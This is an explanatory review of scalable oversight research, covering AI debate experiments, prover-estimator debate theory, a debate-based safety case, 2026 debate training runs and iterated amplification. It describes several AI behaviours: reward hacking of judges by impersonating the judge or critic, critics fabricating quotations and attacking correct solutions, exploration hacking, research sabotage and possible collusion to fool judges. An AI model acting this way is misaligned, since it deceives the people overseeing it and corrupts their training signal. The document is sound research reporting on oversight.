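Irving and colleagues built a website to try debate in plain language. Two people argued over whether a photograph showed a cat or a dog. The judge couldn't see the photograph, but each debater could reveal one pixel of it. The honest side usually won in informal games, but the researchers left formal experiments for later. In 2019 Irving and Askell argued for experiments in which people play every role. Debate can fail because of biases in human judgment, and researchers can study those biases without waiting for better models.

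Such stand-in tests need an overseer gap, which is hard to create among people of similar ability. Researchers can hide information from the judge, as in the photograph game, or use sandwiching, which Cotra described in 2021. In sandwiching, researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get good answers with the model's help, and the researchers check those answers against the experts'.

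In 2022, Bowman and colleagues had participants chat with a language model while answering difficult questions, some about factual knowledge and some about long stories they didn't have time to read. They did better than the model alone or people without it.

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the conversations and found a less encouraging explanation for the results on the factual questions. Participants who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly, and those who sent none did best. People may simply have answered the questions they could and accepted the model's answer to the rest. This strategy can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, but it provides no oversight once the model knows more than the person about everything. The story questions showed no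 such pattern.

Recchia and colleagues also ran an experiment with 192 people and GPT-3.5. The model alone answered 75% of the questions correctly, while people who talked to it got 69%. People who also read its arguments for both answers, a kind of one-turn debate, got 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's own score. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, including Recchia, then studied less restricted debates in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (2026).

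### Whether the judge can read the text

Most early studies of debate in language used QuALITY, a set of hard questions about long stories. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues asked people who knew a story to write a convincing argument for the right answer and another for a wrong one. Judges had a short time with the text, then chose between the answers. The arguments didn't make the judges more accurate. The researchers added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), and judges again did about equally well with and without the arguments.

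A year later, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) reported a positive result with the same set of questions. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, which may be wrong. Michael and colleagues attributed the difference from the earlier studies to their longer debates, the judges' freedom to question the debaters, and the judges' inability to read any of the story.

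A judge who can't see the story learns from every passage a debater brings up, and an opponent can expose a false claim about the text by pointing to the relevant lines. But this only shows that debate can pass on evidence. Debate might help much less if the judge has all the evidence but can't follow the reasoning.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as debaters and kept the text hidden from the judge. They made the debaters more persuasive by generating several candidate speeches and choosing the one that a judge model found most convincing. This made judges more accurate, including those whose preferences had played no part in the selection. The result was encouraging because it suggested that debate might work better as models get better at arguing. Human judges also made fewer errors with debate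 than with consultancy, and their confidence better predicted whether they were right. The advantage remained at every cutoff the researchers used to discard less confident verdicts.

It was less clear that this would hold when nothing was hidden from the judge. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had weaker models judge stronger ones on mathematics, coding, logic and image tasks as well as on reading. When the judge could see all the material, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone, and its advantage over consultancy was smaller. Khan and colleagues had also seen less benefit from debate when the judge could read the passage. A future overseer may likewise be able to read every line of a proof or a program but unable to tell whether it is right.

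In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a model to debate by having it argue against copies of itself and using a preference method to make winning speeches more likely. Judges were more accurate with the trained debaters. The experiment was closer to the 2018 proposal than any earlier language experiment, but the judge again had no access to the story. The researchers also measured the judge's accuracy, not the trained model's, so the result does not reach level 2.

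### Judges who start out wrong

Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that people might believe whatever they want to hear. The judges in Michael and colleagues' experiments began with no strong opinion, so those experiments couldn't test for this problem.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate with 507 people as judges. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that the public knows little about, and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The debaters had three turns each, of at most 100 words, and no hidden text to draw on.

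Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate. With consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance. This is good evidence that debate can correct people's mistakes even when they have the same source material as the debaters. However, guessing would give 50%, so the judges were still wrong far too often for their individual verdicts to make a reliable reward. Carro and colleagues describe the benefit as carrying over to a related question that the debate hadn't covered, but the rise from 50.6% to 58.4% was not statistically significant.

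Irving and colleagues suggested letting several judges vote as one remedy. Carro and colleagues found some support for this, as weighted voting raised the accuracy of groups of people from 45.8% to 65.3%. No way of combining model judges helped significantly. Among individual model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall was not quite statistically significant.

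### When a critic helps a weaker model

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for a condition that would explain these mixed results. In their version of debate, a strong model writes a solution and an equally strong critic decides whether to agree with it. The two models then argue, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. The tasks were programming problems and abstract grid puzzles, and only the answer key was hidden from the judge.

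Debate beat consultancy with three of the five pairs of models. The main gain was a drop of 7 to 10 percentage points in the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted. They rejected correct solutions about as often as before.

In the successful pairs, the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the solution. The judge also treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two pairs, critic and judge were about equally good at recognising errors, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. The gap between critic and judge predicted the outcome better than the judge's ability at the task did. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

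*When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a June update, added competition mathematics. The scores below are macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. In full consultancy, the strong model also defends its solution.

| Task and models (debater / judge) | Full debate | Debate without rebuttals | Full consultancy | Solution only |
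|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 90.6 | 89.6 | 76.6 | 71.9 |
| Puzzles, Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 77.3 | 76.1 | 61.5 | 62.1 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 83.3 | 84.6 | 69.2 | 66.1 |
| Code, gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 79.1 | 77.3 | 77.7 | 78.9 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 73.9 | 75.2 | 74.1 | 72.9 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 69.0 | 70.9 | 53.5 | 64.1 |
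| Maths, gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 74.6 | 72.7 | 68.2 | 75.0 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 57.5 | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 |

Rebuttals made no consistent difference, so one round of criticism gave nearly all of the benefit with less work. The choice of baseline matters more. With gpt-oss on mathematics, the judge did just as well when it saw only the solution as it did with debate. Debate beat consultancy there only because the consultant's defence made the judge worse and the critic reversed that effect. In the first three rows, however, debate beat both baselines by a wide margin.

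One reader objected that macro-F1 could favour debate, because consultancy makes judges more inclined to say yes. Elasky and colleagues replied with accuracy figures, which still showed gains over consultancy, but often smaller ones. On code, the stronger Qwen pair gained 7.6 points in accuracy, compared with about 14 in macro-F1.

They also found that judges depended heavily on the critic being right. For the same Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of relevant cases it identified) was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge mostly accepts the critic's verdict, despite being instructed to check the solution itself. That is harmless if the critic is honest and usually right, but in the 2018 game a dishonest debater could exploit a judge who trusts too easily. The critic in these experiments was free to choose its side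 and wasn't trained to win, which is why the same reader doubted that the method was adversarial debate.

### Agreement instead of argument

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, dropped the contest. In their protocol, two expert models that disagree look for the exact point in dispute, and either may adopt the other's answer. A weaker model then gives the verdict. They tested the protocol on 620 difficult questions, mostly in science, where one expert started with the right answer and the other with a wrong one.

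Judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method, 57.0% when they read independent arguments from the two experts, and 49.2% with standard debate. Picking an expert at random would have been right half the time, so standard debate did not help the judges decide whom to believe.

The result is weak evidence about judging, though. When the experts reached agreement, one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. Always trusting the better expert in each pair would have scored 64.6%, higher than any of the protocols. Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts are generally reliable, so the method offers no protection against two models that agree on something false. With stronger judges, debate did slightly better than disagreement resolution. This fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that a judge needs some ability to check the claims it is given.

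### Putting pressure on untrained debaters

Researchers can imitate some of the pressure of training at inference time by generating many arguments and keeping the ones that do best with the judge. When Elasky and Nakasako picked the best of four speeches on grid puzzles, debate gained more than the alternatives, an early hint that this kind of selection might favour debate.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, developed this into a proxy for training. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each criticism. A weaker model scored the combinations, and the researchers calculated which solution would win if the debater drew $n$ of them at random and kept the one with the highest score. If $r$ is a solution's rank among all $N$ solutions, with $r = N$ the best, the chance of choosing it is:

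$$P(r) = \left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n$$

With 50 solutions, the judge's favourite has a 2% chance of being chosen when $n = 1$ and an 18% chance when $n = 10$. Raising $n$ therefore increases the pressure to please the judge without retraining. It is still expensive, at about $500 per problem for the debaters' side alone.

On programming problems, more pressure to look convincing made solutions win more often but less likely to be correct, which is reward hacking of the judge. Adding a critic reversed the effect, and adding a rebuttal improved accuracy further. Rebuttals also helped on grid puzzles but hurt on formal mathematical proofs. Elasky and colleagues had found no benefit from rebuttals, perhaps because their solutions weren't under pressure to look convincing, although the models and tasks also differed. Selecting the strongest criticisms made no measurable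 difference, so there is no sign yet from these experiments that having two debaters improve against each other adds anything beyond a fixed critic.

The main results come from only 28 problems, and the debaters ran with reasoning turned off to save money. Selection also works on one problem at a time, so it can't discover a trick that works on all of them, such as the fake refusals in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Arcadia Alignment regards success on this test as necessary but not sufficient for training to work. None of the 2026 experiments described so far trained a model on a judge's verdicts, so in late 2026 they don't justify placing debate above level 1. Only training runs could justify that, and two groups published some that year.

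### What an observer could have inferred

By the end of 2018, the experiment had shown that honesty had an advantage in a game where nobody could fake the evidence. It covered two pixel budgets, too few to establish a trend with scale. Debate's lead over random pixels was smaller with six pixels (29.5 points) than with four (37.0), though the judge also had less room to improve with six. Irving and colleagues had identified language as the missing capability but gave no dated measurements from which to predict when models would have it. The evidence was enough to justify human experiments, but it should hardly have changed anyone's estimate of the odds that debate would work.

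By the end of 2022, language models were improving quickly, but the two QuALITY studies had found no benefit from debate. Readers could reasonably have concluded that short debates don't help people who can look at the text themselves, but not that debate fails in general, because people had written the arguments and the gap between debaters and judges was small. The sandwiching experiment offered some hope for AI assistance, but it involved no debate, and nobody had yet pointed out how much of its result might be explained by people simply deferring to the AI.

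At the end of 2024, an observer had good reason to expect debate to help when debaters know something the judge can't see, and to help more as debaters improve. This evidence partly matched the first readiness signal, but almost all of it came from one set of reading questions. The observer had much less reason to expect debate to help when the judge can see the reasoning but can't follow it, because Kenton and colleagues had tested this and got mixed results. Arnesen and colleagues had shown that training debaters can make a judge more accurate, but nobody had shown that a model trained through debate gives better answers.

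## Debate as a training method: the written plan and the runs of 2026

Most experiments on debate involved no training. Meanwhile, theorists studied whether an honest debater with limited computing power can beat a dishonest one. Their results led to a written plan in 2025, and in 2026 researchers published the first serious attempts to train language models to answer questions through debate.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

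The 2018 theory assumed perfect players, who can find the flaw in any false argument. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports that when people debated physics questions in front of human judges, dishonest debaters dodged questions, or used a vague word and settled on its meaning later. Rule changes dealt with both tricks. One new rule, cross-examination, lets a debater question a saved copy of the opponent that doesn't know how the debate continued, so a shifting definition shows up as a contradiction.

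No rule stopped obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments that reach a false conclusion through only a few errors, which neither debater can locate.

In a simple example, two debaters argue about a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has no factors. She divides all the candidates up to the number's square root into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. The honest debater knows that exactly one of these claims is false but has to guess which. He loses if he guesses wrong, because the debate then moves on to a true claim. If he guesses right, she divides that range into ten and he guesses again. Over three rounds, he finds the error in only one debate in 1,000.

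The honest debater could tell the judge that one of the steps must be wrong, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a long, correct proof. Barnes and Christiano thought judges could learn to recognise this particular trick, because a proof that the quick test works is much easier to check than a search for factors.

In physics, judges had no such clue. As far as the researchers could tell, a debater could build a convincing obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied. She starts with the false answer and picks a related claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. She then argues for that claim in the same way, repeating the process many times until she has enough false but plausible claims to support the answer. Honest arguments could be just as long. Two contained around 30 claims each with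 less than half of the argument laid out, and judges often needed at least 99% confidence in a single step to side with the honest debater.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that people could trust a debate only when the argument was small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors. They had no fix for other arguments, so in 2020 debate still needed a new idea as well as a new capability.

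### Protocols for debaters with limited computing power

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) offered a partial fix in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. One model writes out its whole argument, the other points to a step it disputes, and a human judges only that step. They proved that the honest side can win with a moderate amount of computing (polynomial in the size of the problem), even against an opponent with unlimited computing. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. In their example, a human rater would check only a few sentences of a legal contract, even though a misplaced comma anywhere in it can cost millions.

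The drawback is that the model has to write out everything in a form that careful people could check. For a large change to a program, it would have to explain how and why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. The 2018 proposal avoided this work because its debaters expanded only the part in dispute.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, restored that advantage by giving the second debater an easier job. Alice, the prover, argues for an answer. Bob, the estimator, doesn't have to find her mistake and only says how likely her claims are to be true:

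1. Alice gives an answer, and Bob estimates the probability that it is right.
2. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates how likely they are to be true, singly and in combination.
3. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks Bob has got wrong, and says whether his estimate is too high or too low.
4. She breaks that subclaim into smaller ones, and the process repeats until a claim is simple enough for a human to judge.

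Alice earns reward when she correctly predicts the direction of Bob's error, and Bob loses the same amount. The protocol measures the error by comparing Bob's estimate for a claim with what his later estimates for its parts imply. In the last round, it compares his estimate with the human's verdict instead.

In the factoring example, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and that each is equally likely. Each of Alice's ten claims then has a 90% chance of being true, even though her conclusion is certainly false. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will probably pick a true claim, and Bob's estimate for it will be off by 10 percentage points. If she divides that range in the same way, his error in the next round is about 1 point. Her reward is very small, so hiding a flaw from both debaters is no longer worthwhile.

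An honest Alice faces a new difficulty, because Bob can cast a little doubt on every subclaim. The protocol can reward her reliably only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion:

$$P(\text{conclusion changes}) \le \rho \cdot \epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the highest chance that any one subclaim is wrong, and $\rho$ measures how fragile the argument is. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, and the conclusion follows the majority. Overturning that conclusion would require errors in a quarter of the favourable studies, which gives a $\rho$ of 4. A chain of 50 steps that must all hold has a $\rho$ of 50, because one error anywhere breaks it.

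Stable arguments also reduce the number of debates needed for training. In the factoring example, an honest debater who guesses catches the flaw once in 1,000 debates, so training would receive almost no useful signal. Prover-estimator debate with three rounds and a $\rho$ of 4 would, in theory, need on the order of $4^3$, or 64, debates.

When Alice has only unstable arguments, she loses even if she is right. The protocol therefore rejects some true claims to avoid accepting false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suspect that mathematical proofs may often be unstable and suggest having software check them instead.

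The theorem proves that a suitable estimator exists and needs only somewhat more computing than Alice. It doesn't show how to train Bob, and the construction in the proof uses the true answers. The bound on computing also grows about eightfold with each subclaim that Alice adds per round, so she can use only a few. The main theorem in the first version was wrong because it defined stability with the wrong kind of probability. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and corrected the error, and the revised version is from July 2026. Other theorists want to do without the second debater. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), for example, studies protocols with a single prover for tasks that depend on human judgement.

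### The written plan

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a company would have to show to rely on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. This one, from the UK AI Security Institute, concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by making up results.

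The agent would work for about 12 hours at a time in a data centre with no outside connection, then send back something like a research paper. The company would train the agent through debate before and during its use, hold several debates about each finished paper, and use the paper only if it passed all of them.

The safety case makes four claims: the agent has learned to play the debate game well, playing well means being mostly honest, the agent stays honest while in use, and its remaining errors can't cause serious harm. These claims depend on several assumptions:

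| Assumption | Why the plan needs it | Evidence offered in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training finds the best strategies for both debaters | The guarantees apply only to debaters that play well | Results for much simpler games |
| The models don't avoid strategies that would earn more reward | A model could hold back a good argument so that training doesn't reinforce it (exploration hacking) | None, but a list of research ideas |
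| Obfuscated arguments don't win | Otherwise a false claim could survive debate | An expected proof for prover-estimator debate |
| Arguments are stable | Otherwise the protocol gives no useful answer | None |
| Step-by-step argument leads to the truth | Research taste, for instance, may be hard to defend this way, and a false argument can change its definitions halfway | Theoretical arguments |
| Judges make few systematic errors | Random errors average out in training, but debaters can learn to exploit consistent ones | None yet, but suggestions for trial debates |
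| Retraining during use keeps up with changes in behaviour | The agent may meet situations that training didn't cover | The design of the retraining |
| A few errors can't do much damage | Debate limits how often the agent is wrong, not how bad each error is | Isolation and regular resets of the data centre |

Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone could yet make a strong case for safety from this sketch. The sketch comes closer to a written path than anything in the 2018 proposal, since it names each claim and usually the kind of evidence that would support it. It still falls short of the strict definition because it has no test for stability or for its guess that exploration hacking is the main way training could go wrong. It also relied on prover-estimator debate, whose first published proof contained the error.

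### An attempt with small models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) describe what they call the first attempt to train models from start to finish on a version of prover-estimator debate. The prover and the estimator both started as a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and later runs used models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The models debated answers to the QuALITY reading questions from earlier debate studies. Larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, stood in for the human judge.

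Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60%, and its probabilities did not improve consistently. The prover usually lost reward and behaved much like the untrained model. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave each a probability near 50%.

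Guan and Hou argue that the failures are structural and not due to the models' small size. They believe ordinary training can't turn the game's incentives into the behaviour the theory predicts. Their results don't establish this. The prover barely changed during training, so the results can't show where its incentives would lead, and they themselves list small models and short debates among the limitations. They also didn't measure obfuscation, the problem the protocol was designed to solve.

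Their setup also differed from the theory in an important way, because the estimator learned from the larger models' verdicts on its subclaims at every level, whereas the protocol uses a judge only at the end. They found that a simple implementation with small models doesn't work, partly because the judge's verdicts were noisy. They recommend making those verdicts reliable first, then training the estimator alone, and only then training both together. Computing time was another obstacle, as the largest model took four days to complete 120 rounds of training.

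### Google DeepMind's training run

Google DeepMind used a simpler game and much more capable models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), Alice solved a mathematics problem, Bob criticised her solution, and a judge decided whether her final answer was right. The game had no subclaims or probabilities.

A single model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, learned both roles. Each player could reason privately before writing the text that the others saw. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed fixed throughout training. On its own, it solved about 66% of the problems. The trained model started slightly below that level and quickly passed it, so the judge was weaker than the model it judged for most of the training.

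The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went to Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. They had known answers, but in the debate runs the researchers used these only to measure accuracy. They compared debate with training on the judge's votes alone, which is ordinary RLAIF, and with training on the true answers:

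| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.63% | Fell |
| Judge with a critic (debate) | 4 | 74.74% | Held |
| True answers | 1 | 77.30% | Held |

Debate's peak was 2.11 percentage points higher than the judge's alone. Training on the true answers gained 4.67 points, so debate recovered a little under half of the possible improvement:

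$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 45\%$$

This percentage is less certain than it looks because the upper figure comes from a single run. If the true ceiling were 75.85%, the lower end of the researchers' 95% interval, the same gain would be about 66% of the gap. They also calculated a 99.87% probability that debate's peak really is higher than the baseline's, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

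### Why the plateau matters more than the peak

More importantly, accuracy with debate levelled off and stayed there, whereas with the judge alone it rose for a while and then fell, even as the reward continued to rise. In this experiment, the researchers could have stopped the judge-only run at its peak because they had an answer key. On tasks without one, they wouldn't know when accuracy had started to fall, so a method that stays near its peak would be much safer to use.

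The baseline's accuracy fell because Alice learned to hack the reward. She inserted comments written as if they came from the judge or Bob, used an authoritative tone, and sometimes declared a problem flawed. About 90% of her solutions contained such impersonation 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The Llama policy in Liu and colleagues' work produced similar fake verdicts, though that model came from a different company and the task was of a different kind.

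Debate largely prevented this. Alice still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but she didn't show the same hacking, and the judge's verdicts matched the answer key about as well as before. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the peak was higher because a more reliable judge let Alice keep learning mathematics for longer. They can't fully explain why the judge stayed reliable.

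Simpler remedies did not work. Showing the judge two solutions side by side led to faster hacking, and making Alice write in short numbered steps lowered her accuracy. In preliminary tests, using a critic that didn't train alongside Alice worked no better than using none, and sometimes worse. This differs from Arcadia Alignment's selection test, where stronger criticisms added little, but that test involved no training.

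### A weaker judge

The plan is most useful if debate can make up for a judge's weakness. Kenton and colleagues tested this by stopping the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself.

The baseline policy hacked this weaker judge faster than it had the original judge. Adding Bob helped, and letting Alice reply to him raised accuracy further, nearly to the level debate had reached with the stronger judge. Her reply made no difference with the stronger judge, which was already performing well. Debate's supporters would hope for this pattern, since the extra argument helped when the judge was weaker.

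The debates led to better solutions, but much of what the debaters wrote was bluster. Bob made up quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the question, and the weaker judge often believed him. Alice answered with capital letters and accusations.

In another test, the researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers. At first she followed the instruction, and sometimes revealed it by accident, but she gradually stopped following it because correct answers earned more reward. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test. An instruction is easier to train away than a goal that a model has learned.

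### Critics that hack the judge

Bob caused the most trouble, because his criticisms grew longer when he could write as much as he liked. The judge tended to favour longer text, so he won almost every debate, and Alice's accuracy then collapsed. The researchers solved this by penalising criticisms over a set length, and limits of 50, 100 and 150 words worked about equally well. The researchers think hacking the judge is probably the normal outcome of debate training without some restriction of this kind.

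Even with the limit, Bob learned to attack correct solutions. His instructions were to confirm them, and early in training he often did, but his reward depended only on Alice losing. By the end he rarely conceded, and when he couldn't find a real gap in her reasoning, he complained about the wording of the question.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue in a post with the same title (2026) that this may be acceptable because a company would use only Alice's solution and discard the rest. They compare Bob to a lawyer who argues as hard as possible for one side. They also admit that bold text and demands for a verdict fall well short of that ideal, and that a word limit could prevent Bob from explaining a subtle error.

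Bob had more trouble persuading the judge than finding errors. He learned to classify Alice's solutions reasonably well when trained on the answer key, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or too hard to change. Either problem would limit how much a better critic can help.

*RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) independently found similar behaviour. The experiment trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as both proposer and critic, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge. The problems came from MATH, an older and easier set of competition questions. As in the DeepMind run, the judge never saw the answers.

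The proposer's accuracy rose in every run. With the Llama judge, its final accuracy under debate was between the results of training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on the true answers. With Qwen3 itself as the judge, the three methods did about equally well, probably because that judge was nearly perfect from the start.

The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In the longer version of the game, the critic first agreed that the solution looked correct, then attacked it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. After about 50 training steps, the Llama judge began rejecting many more correct solutions, and its verdicts became much less accurate.

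The proposer still improved. Each training step compared eight solutions to the same problem and reinforced those that scored above the group's average, so even a judge that rejects most solutions can give a useful signal if it rejects good ones slightly less often. A critic that always won would eliminate this signal, because reward would no longer depend on quality.

Wells and colleagues blame the rules of the game, under which the critic gains nothing by being honest and has the last word. They suggest penalising criticisms that the proposer can show to be false, or having both sides make their final statements simultaneously. DeepMind's weaker-judge test fits this diagnosis, since giving Alice the last word helped, although it also gave her more room to argue.

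The researchers offer their accuracy results only as "signs-of-life". The main comparison used a single random seed, so chance could explain some of the differences. The researchers also put more work into the debate prompts than the baseline prompts, and did not test a critic that stays fixed during training. Kenton and colleagues add that Qwen3 could already solve most of these problems, which they think is why Wells and colleagues limited how much the model could write. If so, some of the improvement may have been recovery from that limit. A run cost about $250, so other groups could repeat the experiment with more seeds.

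### Level of use and the assumptions still untested

A short form of debate reached level 2 in August 2026. The model that Kenton and colleagues trained with a critic did better than one trained with the judge alone, and kept its advantage. The evidence comes from one laboratory and one kind of task, with a judge only somewhat weaker than the policy. The researchers had to lower the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value to keep the game stable, and only half of each training batch improved Alice's solutions, so they took longer to reach their best accuracy.

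Debate has not reached level 3, because no company has publicly reported using it to train a deployed model. It is further from level 4. Competition problems have definite answers, and a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one on questions of judgement. Prover-estimator debate has not reached level 2, because Guan and Hou's models never learned to play it.

The 2026 runs tested only some of the plan's assumptions. Guan and Hou tested whether training finds good strategies, and at their scale it didn't. Kenton and colleagues offer better evidence on this. They matched each debater against earlier and later versions of its opponent, and found that both improved at first and then stopped improving, without cycling through the same strategies. This suggests that training stabilized, but not that it found the best strategies.

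Wells and colleagues mainly tested whether judges make few systematic errors, as did the DeepMind run. In both cases, the critics found errors and exploited them. Buhl and colleagues had expected the quality of judgements to be among the hardest parts of their plan, although they were thinking of human judges and models that imitate them.

Nobody has yet tested in training whether obfuscated arguments lose. In the DeepMind game, Bob sees a complete solution and can attack any part of it, so there is no long chain of subclaims in which to hide an error. None of the runs measured stability or whether models hold back good strategies. Brown-Cohen and Kenton note that models that are already misaligned could cooperate to fool the judge, and that their approach assumes training starts before that happens.

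The plan was a better guide to problems than to which protocol would work first. It identified errors by the judge as a serious threat 15 months before the DeepMind run. But that run, the first clear training success, did not use the plan's protocol, prover-estimator debate, so a forecaster waiting for that protocol to work would have missed it. Still, Wells and colleagues chose a game with one proposer and one critic partly because prover-estimator debate also gives its two players different jobs.

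## Iterated amplification and its idealized form

In iterated amplification, people split a hard question into easier ones instead of judging an argument about it, as they do in debate. Two of debate's three inventors helped propose the method five months after debate. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, wanted a training signal for tasks "beyond human scale", such as designing a city's transit system. Nobody can take in everything that matters to such a design, and finding out how well it works could take ten years.

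### How the training works

The method needs a person, $H$, and a model, $X$, that answers questions. Training has four parts:

1. $H$ receives a question and asks $X$ a subquestion. After reading the answer, $H$ asks another, up to a fixed number, and then combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
2. A second model, $H'$, learns to predict which subquestions $H$ asks and how $H$ combines the answers.
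3. $H'$ takes over from $H$ and works with $X$ on many more questions, which saves human time.
4. $X$ learns to give the resulting answers directly, without any subquestions.

All four run at the same time. $H$ has to keep supplying examples because $X$'s answers change as it learns. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) writes $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$ for a person answering questions with access to a model $M$. In that notation, each round trains a new model to imitate the person and the old model working together:

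$$M_{n+1} \approx \mathrm{Amp}(M_n)$$

One puzzle in the 2018 experiments is equivalent to following a card through repeated shuffles. Suppose every shuffle moves the card in position 1 to position 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 2, and 2 to 7. $H$ can look up what a single shuffle does.

In the first round, $H$ is asked where card 1 ends up after two shuffles. $X$ is still untrained, so $H$ works alone. $H$ looks up where one shuffle sends position 1, which is 3, and then where it sends position 3, which is 5. In the same way, $H$ works out that two shuffles take a card from position 5 to position 7. $X$ trains on many answers like these until it can give the result of two shuffles immediately.

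In the second round, the question is where card 1 ends up after four shuffles. $H$ asks $X$ where two shuffles take a card from position 1, and $X$ answers 5. $H$ then asks where two shuffles take a card from position 5, and $X$ answers 7. $H$ gives 7 as the answer, and $X$ learns to work out four shuffles directly. Five rounds are enough for any number of shuffles up to 63, though $H$ never combines more than three short steps.

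AlphaZero learned board games in a similar way, by imitating the results of a search that used its own current network. The rules of the game determined who had won, whereas in amplification only $H$'s choices determine what counts as a good answer.

### Puzzles with a program in place of the person

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five puzzles. Besides the shuffling problem, $X$ had to find the value of a variable in a chain of definitions, sum a function over all inputs that fit a pattern, measure the shortest route between two points in a network, and find the label attached to a group of connected points. The puzzles started small and grew until most involved 64 items.

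A hand-written program stood in for $H$. It split each question correctly and could look up basic facts, such as whether two points were neighbours.

$X$ learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. The model trained on correct answers needed tens of millions of them, while amplification called the program only 6,000 to 24,000 times, depending on the task, because learning to split a question is much easier than learning to answer it.

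This showed that training can be stable even though $X$ learns from a target that keeps changing. The researchers acknowledged that it could not show whether people can split up real problems, because they had chosen puzzles for which somebody could write the splitting program in advance.

### HCH, a tree with no bottom

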